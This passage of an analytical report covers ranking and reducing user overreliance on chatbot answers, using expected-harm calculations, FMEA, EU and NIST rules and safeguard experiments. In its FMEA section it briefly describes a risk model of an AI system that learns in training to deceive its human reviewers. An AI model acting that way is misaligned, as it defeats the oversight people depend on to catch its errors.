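$$H = V \times e \times a \times h$$

where $V$ is the number of answers, $e$ is the error rate, $a$ is the error acceptance rate and $h$ is the average harm from one accepted error. The product's logs supply $V$, and a graded sample of answers supplies estimates of $e$ and $a$. The harm weight $h$ is a judgement. It can be in dollars, hours or any other unit, as long as the unit is the same in every cell. Here, one unit is the harm from a bad travel idea, such as a wasted afternoon.

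The table adds invented monthly volumes, acceptance rates and harm weights to the four cells mapped earlier.

| Cell | Gap | Answers | Error rate | Errors accepted | Harm per accepted error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel ideas | −0.05 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 90% | 1 | 45,000 |
| Medicine interactions | +0.03 | 100,000 | 10% | 80% | 50 | 400,000 |
| Tax allowances | +0.18 | 50,000 | 30% | 70% | 10 | 105,000 |
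| Document summaries | +0.10 | 400,000 | 20% | 60% | 2 | 96,000 |

Medicines account for 62% of the expected harm, although their gap is only 0.03. Ranking by gap would put tax first, while ranking by the number of accepted errors would put summaries first, with 48,000, and medicines last, with 8,000.

The gap is still useful for choosing the kind of safeguard. Users expect about 7% of the answers about medicines to be wrong, and 10% are, so telling them the true error rate would probably change little. They need fewer wrong answers or a way to recognise the wrong ones. Users misjudge the error rate of the tax answers by much more, so telling them the true rate could change many more decisions.

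The formula is accurate only if users are as likely to accept a dangerous error as a trivial one. Suppose that one in ten wrong answers about medicines does 410 units of harm and the other nine do 10 units each, for an average of 50. Users accept eight of the ten, so the formula gives 400 units. If the dangerous answer is always one of the two they reject, the true figure is 80. If they always accept it, the figure is 480. A company that suspects users accept dangerous errors at a different rate from trivial ones should put the dangerous questions in a separate cell.

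### How firm the ranking is

The harm weights are the least certain part of the calculation, so the company should check how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. Medicines stay ahead of tax as long as an accepted error about medicines does at least 13 times as much harm as a bad travel idea. Tax would also overtake medicines if its weight rose from 10 to more than 38, and so would summaries if theirs rose from 2 to more than 8. Medicines are therefore fairly secure in first place, but tax would lose second place to summaries if the weight for summaries were 2.2 instead of 2.

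Both rates are also subject to sampling error. If the company graded 100 answers about medicines and found 10 errors, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from about 6% to 17%. The acceptance rate is less certain because it comes from only those 10 wrong answers. If users accepted eight of them, the true acceptance rate could be from 49% to 94%. With both rates at the bottom of their ranges, the expected harm from medicines would be about 135,000, which is still more than the estimate for tax.

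A company without acceptance rates can set $a$ to 1 in every cell, which assumes that users accept every error. The expected harm is then 500,000 for medicines, 160,000 for summaries, 150,000 for tax and 50,000 for travel. These are upper limits, but they are enough for the company to decide where to begin.

### Harm avoided for each dollar

A safeguard can lower any of the four factors. Declining to answer some questions lowers the volume, better sources lower the error rate, a warning may lower the acceptance rate, and advice about when to call a doctor may lower the harm from an error. To choose between safeguards, the company needs to estimate how much harm each would prevent and how much it would cost.

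Some safeguards need to cover only part of a cell. In the earlier example, questions about rarer combinations of medicines made up a fifth of the medicine questions but produced 76% of the errors. If those errors are as harmful as the others and users accept them as often, they account for 304,000 of the 400,000 units of expected harm.

Suppose that a pharmacist's review costs $4 an answer and prevents 80% of the harm. Giving the model current tax tables to search prevents half of the harm from tax answers, and showing the source passages beside each summary prevents a quarter of the harm from summaries. (These figures are also invented.)

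| Safeguard | Harm avoided | Monthly cost | Harm avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all answers about medicines | 320,000 | $400,000 | 0.8 |
| Review answers about rarer combinations | 243,200 | $80,000 | 3.0 |
| Add current tax tables | 52,500 | $5,000 | 10.5 |
| Show source passages beside summaries | 24,000 | $12,000 | 2.0 |

The tax tables prevent the most harm per dollar, although tax answers do only about a quarter as much harm as answers about medicines. The last three safeguards together cost $97,000 and prevent almost as much harm as a $400,000 review of every answer about medicines does.

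A company with a tight budget can still choose the wrong safeguards if it ranks them by return per dollar. A manager with $80,000 who started with the tax tables could no longer afford to review the rarer combinations. Tax tables and source passages together would avoid 76,500 units of harm, while spending the whole budget on the review would avoid 243,200.

A safeguard can also do harm by making users reject correct answers. Suppose a warning makes users reject an additional 5% of all answers, right and wrong. For medicines, this avoids 25,000 units of harm from errors. Users also reject 4,500 more correct answers, but if each rejection does 2 units of harm, the total is 9,000 units and the warning still does more good than harm. For travel ideas, the same warning avoids only 2,500 units of harm and makes users reject 47,500 more good suggestions. If each suggestion is worth even a tenth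 of a unit, users lose 4,750 units and are worse off with the warning.

### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long ranked risks in a similar way with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how a team lists the ways each part of a process could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and measures against it. To rank the failures, the team scores each one for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) defines the *risk priority number* as the product of these scores.

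Severity corresponds to the harm weight, and occurrence corresponds to the error rate. Detection corresponds roughly to the error acceptance rate, because the user is often the last person who could catch a wrong answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, among the human and organisational conditions that affect how technical failures are detected and contained.

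The usual scoring scales can be too coarse for chatbots. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives the worst occurrence score, "inevitable", to failures that happen more than 5% of the time, and the worst detection score to failures with a more than 20% chance of going unnoticed. Medicines, tax and summaries would all get the worst score on both, so severity alone would decide their order. These scales suit processes in which failures are rare and staff catch most of them. A company could draw up its own, since FMEA scales commonly vary between companies and products.

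Another weakness of multiplying scores is that a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a severity of 4. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales gets a risk priority number of 40. One that scores 4 on all three gets 64 and ranks higher, even if a severity of 10 means that someone dies. The expected-harm formula multiplies quantities instead of scores, although one of those quantities is a judgement.

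One advantage of FMEA is that a company can use it before launch, when it has no users to observe. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* calls the scoring subjective because reliable data are often missing, but a team can start with expert guesses and later replace them with measurements from the map. FMEA also makes the team look for causes. If most of the wrong tax answers used last year's allowances, updating the sources would probably help more than adding a warning.

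FMEA can also draw attention to failures that have never happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* applies an extension of FMEA to an AI system that learns in training to trick its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the probability as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the risk justifies significant investment. A map built from graded answers would give this failure an error rate of zero until someone observed it.

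### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to address overreliance, but it doesn't tell them how to prioritize it. The Act's current rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and guard against automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

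*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats Article 14's awareness requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. Article 14 sets no limit on the error acceptance rate and doesn't require anyone to measure it, so a system might meet the requirement even if its overseers accepted most errors. Some causes of overreliance are also outside the provider's direct control. If an employer gives each reviewer 500 cases a day, each case will get little scrutiny, however well the provider designed the screen.

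The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer accepts 80% of wrong matches and they judge independently, 64% will still get through. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure will be closer to 80%.

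Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products. A general chatbot that suggests holidays and explains tax allowances would probably fall outside it. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which fits a ranking by expected harm better than a ranking by the gap between trust and accuracy.

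The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

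Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest.

### NIST's profile for generative AI

American guidance comes closer to the expected-harm calculation, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a profile for generative AI, released on 26 July 2024. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and says organisations may wish to allocate resources accordingly.

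One of the profile's 12 risks, "human-AI configuration", covers people treating a system as human, avoiding it without good reason, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. It therefore includes under-reliance, which Article 14 does not mention. NIST warns that automation bias can make other risks worse, including the risk from confidently stated false answers. This matches the formula, in which a higher acceptance rate increases the harm from a given error rate.

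Several of NIST's suggested actions would fit into work on a map. They include continually tracking the outcomes of human-AI configurations, recording when human operators override a system, deciding which kinds of question a system should refuse, and setting minimum performance thresholds for approving a release. A threshold would be useful for a cell in which a single error could kill someone, because a company may not want to weigh such errors against a large number that only waste people's time.

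The profile is more than two years old, and NIST is revising the broader framework it accompanies (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, 2023). Overreliance is not on that list, but it isn't clear how the revised framework will address it.

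In March 2026, NIST published a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, based on three workshops and 87 papers. Monitoring how people interact with a system made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material in the papers, and it raised a wider range of difficulties than other kinds of monitoring. NIST suggests this could mean the subject is relatively underexplored.

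### What companies publish

No AI company appears to have published a map comparing its users' trust with its product's accuracy, but OpenAI publishes tests for a different kind of reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

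In one of the tests for that update, language models grade whether the model's responses break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-5.1 also covered emotional reliance, using conversations modelled on difficult ones from real use.

These tests grade what the model writes, not what users do with it. A model could pass all of them even if its users accepted most of its wrong answers about medicines. The conversations are also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations come closer to measuring users' behaviour, but they don't compare how often users accept right and wrong answers.

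The known harms from overreliance are often isolated cases, so companies could object that it isn't a serious problem in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that evidence is scarce partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance in conversations with language models, and they argue that companies shouldn't wait for widespread harm before acting. The lack of measurement is a good reason to start measuring, but it isn't evidence that the harm is large. A company could soon get a better idea of whether the objection holds for its own product by grading a few hundred answers in its riskiest cells.

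### Will better models remove the problem?

Another objection is that overreliance will matter less as models improve, because there will be fewer errors for people to accept. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors become harder to detect as answers become more convincing. They add that AI systems will still need human oversight for legal and social reasons.

Suppose a new model makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but users accept a much larger share of them.

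| | Old model | New model | New model, three times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors accepted | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Accepted errors | 5 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

If use stays the same, the objection is right about the number of accepted errors. It falls from 5 to 1.8 per 100 answers, even though users have become much worse at catching errors. The number would still fall to 2 if users accepted every error, so more convincing mistakes alone can't cancel out an improvement this large.

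Increased use can raise the total number of errors people accept, even when the model is better. If people ask three times as many questions, they accept 5.4 errors for every 5 they accepted before. The total rises whenever use exceeds about 2.8 times its earlier level. Harm would also rise if use stayed constant but people began to trust the better model with questions on which an error did three times as much damage.

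Whether more accepted errors leave people worse off depends on what they would have done without the model. If they would have taken the extra 200 questions to a website that misled people 5% of the time, they would have accepted 10 errors instead of 3.6 from the model. If they would have asked a specialist who was nearly always right, the extra use does harm.

The rise in acceptance from 50% to 90% is also an assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect some rise, and NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable. But in the food assistance experiment, caseworkers did not agree with accurate chatbots significantly more often than with inaccurate ones. That was a single test of 45 questions, and people who use a system daily for a year may respond differently.

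The point about human oversight is stronger. With the old model in the table, a reviewer catches one error in every 20 answers. With the new model, they catch one in every 500. At five minutes per answer, the time needed to catch an error rises from under two hours to almost 42. An organisation that kept the same reviewers for legal reasons would pay far more per error caught, and might do better to have them review only the riskiest answers.

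Improvements in accuracy may also miss the cells with the most expected harm. In the four-cell example, 10% of answers are wrong. Suppose an update halves the error rate for travel, tax and summaries but leaves it unchanged for medicines. The overall error rate falls by nearly half, to 5.3%, but expected harm falls by only 19%, from 646,000 to 523,000. Medicines then account for 76% of the remaining harm.

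## Which safeguards bring trust closer to accuracy?

To choose between safeguards, a company needs to know how much harm each would prevent. Experiments provide some figures, but these are useful only if they show both how often people with the safeguard accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones. If both rates fall by the same amount, the safeguard has made people more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

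### Confidence scores

A confidence score shows the user how likely an answer is to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested such scores on 72 people, who predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, participants chose between their own prediction and a model's. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model 75%. Half of them also saw how often the model was right about similar people.

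As intended, people who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not improve the accuracy of the final predictions.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* attributes this to users being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same score. Suppose a model gives 40 answers a score of 60%, and 24 of them are right. A user who believes the score is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 16 answers are wrong. Accepting all 40 results in 16 errors, while rejecting them all results in 18 if the user would be right 55% of the time alone. The best choice is therefore to accept all 40, as an overtrusting user would have done without the score.

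The confidence score would help someone who could get more than 60% right alone or look the answers up. Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. With only nine people in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The Irvine participants were in a similar position. They were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but did not choose better answers.

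More detailed uncertainty scores don't solve this problem. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw shading on the uncertain words. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open links. No format reliably improved accuracy.

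### Hedges on individual answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" can help people catch errors if it appears on the wrong answers and seldom on the right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which 210 people read recorded exchanges between a person and an AI that was placing puzzle pieces. They judged whether the AI had picked the piece the person meant, usually without seeing the board.

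With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. When the messages described each piece precisely and included a hedge when the move was wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

However, the researchers placed the hedges using their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which a product wouldn't have. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions. That uncertainty had an AUC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors, where 0.5 is chance.

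The hedges that models add unprompted are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A company should therefore measure how well its model's hedges predict errors before encouraging users to rely on them.

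### Sources and visible contradictions

Users can check an answer against its sources. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and links to sources.

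| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded plausible. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, a rare case of a safeguard improving both. Even with sources, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

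Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the system is. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanation does more good than harm once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

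Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and in the Penn State experiment about half of those offered an optional checking tool didn't use it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and fabricated references could have the opposite effect.

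Contradictions within an answer can also alert users to errors. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight these contradictions. None of the right answers contained any, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless contradiction.

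Explanations are less useful when they don't refer to specific evidence in the question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone did. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations that referred to such evidence increased appropriate switching by 12%.

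### Disclosing known weaknesses

If users know when a system tends to fail, they may be able to adjust their trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this on 418 people in the UK, who each assessed 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before they began, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

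The group that learned about the AI's weakness rated its predictions as about 6 percentage points more accurate than a group that had received little information. General trust in the system did not differ once the researchers allowed for differences between the participants. The group that learned about the weakness had also seen examples of the AI's predictions, which the low-information group had not. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of a group that saw examples without the demonstration of the weakness. The examples are therefore a simpler explanation for the higher ratings, though candour about the weakness may have made the system seem more trustworthy.

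How well people's ratings matched the AI's performance varied much more with the cases they saw than with the introduction. The study suggests that a page of known limitations, read once before use, is a weak safeguard. Participants rated predictions but didn't decide whether to act on them, so the study doesn't measure how often people accept wrong predictions or reject right ones.

### Requiring a first answer or a delay

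A company can make users think before they see the AI's answer, though it can't pay them to be careful, as some experiments did. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this with photographs of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement, with suggestions from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and others saw it immediately.

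Among 199 people, the three ways of making people think did not differ significantly in their results. When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, these methods together reduced acceptance of the suggestion from 64% to 48% and increased how often people picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the methods recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

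Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with a required pause or first answer (57%) as without (56%). Since accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals with wrong suggestions, these figures imply that it fell about 5 points on the rest, from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the pause or first answer would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. This kind of safeguard is therefore better suited to tasks on which the system is often wrong.

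### General disclaimers

The easiest safeguard to add is a standard reminder to verify the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a reminder with two alternatives in an experiment with 400 people. One alternative highlighted uncertain words in GPT-4o's advice, and the other limited the advice so that it stopped short of giving the answer. Participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated how many beans were in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing the advice.

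These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

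All three safeguards reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer also appeared to make people reject more correct advice, though this effect may be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice that people followed.

That is surprising, because the same disclaimer appeared on both right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which was which. The disclaimer may have made people read more carefully, or the result may be due to chance. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times, using three definitions of following advice on the beans, and this was the only significant result (p = 0.04). No safeguard significantly improved the ratio on the beans.

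Each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, as they do with frequent false alarms. They suggest showing the disclaimer only where errors are especially common, and a company could use its map to find those places.

### Refusal and referral

Refusing to answer keeps users from accepting a system's errors, but it also denies them its right answers. In the invented map, wrong answers about rarer combinations of medicines do 304,000 units of harm a month. Refusing all 20,000 questions about them would avoid that harm but withhold 12,400 right answers. Refusal would be worthwhile if losing a right answer did less than about 25 units of harm on average.

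This assumes that users who get a refusal don't find a wrong answer elsewhere. They currently accept about 30 wrong answers for every 100 of these questions. If they accepted wrong answers from a website just as often, refusing would prevent almost none of these errors.

Withholding only the final answer is a milder option. When the advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment left out the last step of the bean calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People had to finish the calculation themselves, and some apparently didn't think it was worth the effort.

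Referring users to a pharmacist or lawyer could work better than either, because the professional can supply the right answer. But it helps only if users act on the referral and can get an appointment in time. Few if any experiments seem to have measured how many chatbot users consult a professional after being referred. A company could start by asking a random sample of referred users a week later whether they had consulted anyone and, if not, what they did instead.

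### Matching the safeguard to the cell

The pattern of trust in a cell suggests which safeguards to try first.

| Pattern in the cell | Safeguards to try first |
|---|---|
| Users overrate nearly all the answers | Accurate expectations, such as a stated error rate for that task |
| Users can't tell right answers from wrong ones | Signals on individual answers, such as sources, well-placed hedges or marked contradictions |
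| One accepted error can do severe harm | Better accuracy, review by a professional, or a block |

In the invented map, users expect 12% of the answers about tax allowances to be wrong, but 30% are. Telling them "about 3 in 10 of these answers contain an error" could persuade someone with $50 at stake to spend $10 on checking the answer. The warning should appear only on tax questions, because users already trust the travel answers too little and the warning would lower that trust further.

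Showing users examples may work better than stating a percentage. In the skin cancer study, the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites similar research in which people's acceptance of a model's predictions depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. A tax product could show new users five graded answers, including one or two convincing errors.

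For questions about medicines, users' expectations are already close to the true error rate, so they mainly need to know which answers are wrong. If the model's hedges have an AUC of 0.56, they barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and adding them would mostly alarm people about good answers. It would be better to start by showing users the source passages and having a pharmacist review answers about the rarer drug combinations, where a mistake could be serious.

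### Lower trust or a more trustworthy system?

Some researchers question whether safeguards should aim to lower users' trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a model's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in scientific papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and points out what the answer omits. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit AI-written text about Mars missions, and did a similar task with ordinary source links.

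Participants' trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail than without it, at 3.68 compared with 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they kept about as much of the AI's text, with similarity scores of 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no edits. Many blamed the time limit of about 20 minutes, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The score counts changed words, so it can't show whether participants removed errors. Still, the experiment suggests that lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less reliance.

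Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that always lowering trust could lead people to underuse a good system, and they suggest making the model trustworthy instead. Their matching software could help by counting unsupported claims and omissions before a model's release, but it would need human supervision. In a test, it found 88% of the claims that people had labelled.

For the tax answers, lowering users' expectations from 88% to 70% would close the gap between trust and accuracy, and so would raising accuracy from 70% to 88%. A company that judged itself only by the gap would treat these outcomes as equal, even though 30 answers in 100 would still be wrong in the first case and only 12 in the second.

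Language models come with no guarantee of correctness, so some errors will always remain and users will still need help recognising them, however much the models improve. In the invented tax cell, the product gets 30% of its answers wrong and users accept 70% of those, which makes 21 accepted errors per 100 answers. Halving either rate halves that number. Halving the error rate also produces 15 more right answers, while most ways of making users more sceptical lead them to reject some right ones. Improving accuracy is therefore the better option where the company can do it at a reasonable cost, and it can use other safeguards for the errors that remain.

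Benk and Sokol object to both aims when a decision has no settled goal or list of options. They argue that trusting an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also wait, take a small step or follow a rule. An AI system could help them choose between these strategies or work out what they want. A more accurate measurement of the path would not have helped the hiker in the storm, who needed a tool that asked about shelter.

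They acknowledge that this makes success harder to judge, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision good after a head injury. Their objection doesn't apply to well-defined problems, so it doesn't weaken the case for safeguards on drug doses and tax allowances. But a source link or confidence score won't much help someone decide whether to change careers.

### Testing a safeguard in a product

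Results from experiments with puzzles and bean jars may not carry over to a particular product, so a company should test a safeguard on its own users. It should show the safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users and not to the rest. Choosing users at random is safer than choosing answers at random, because someone who sees a warning on half of the answers may assume that the others have passed a check.

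The company then has graders score a random sample of answers from both groups without knowing which group each came from, and checks whether users acted on those answers. The safeguard must not affect the grades. In the CRiDiT chatbot, for example, corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness because each correction counted as evidence in the system's favour.

Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow all the advice of a very accurate system will do well even if they can't tell good advice from bad. The company should therefore report how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a test on tax questions gives these (invented) results.

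| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70% | 90% |
| General warning | 60% | 80% |
| Source passages | 60% | 88% |

In 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, the warning and the source passages each stop users from accepting 30 wrong answers. But the warning also makes users reject 70 more right answers, while the passages make them reject only 14 more. If the company counts only accepted errors, the two safeguards will look equally good.

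The company needs about 350 wrong answers in each group, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that users accept. If 30% of answers are wrong, it would have to grade nearly 1,200 answers per group to find that many. For medicines, where 10% of answers are wrong, it would have to grade about 3,500.

The test should run for at least several weeks, and the company should compare the first week with the last. If the warning reduces accepted errors only in the first week, users have probably stopped reading it.
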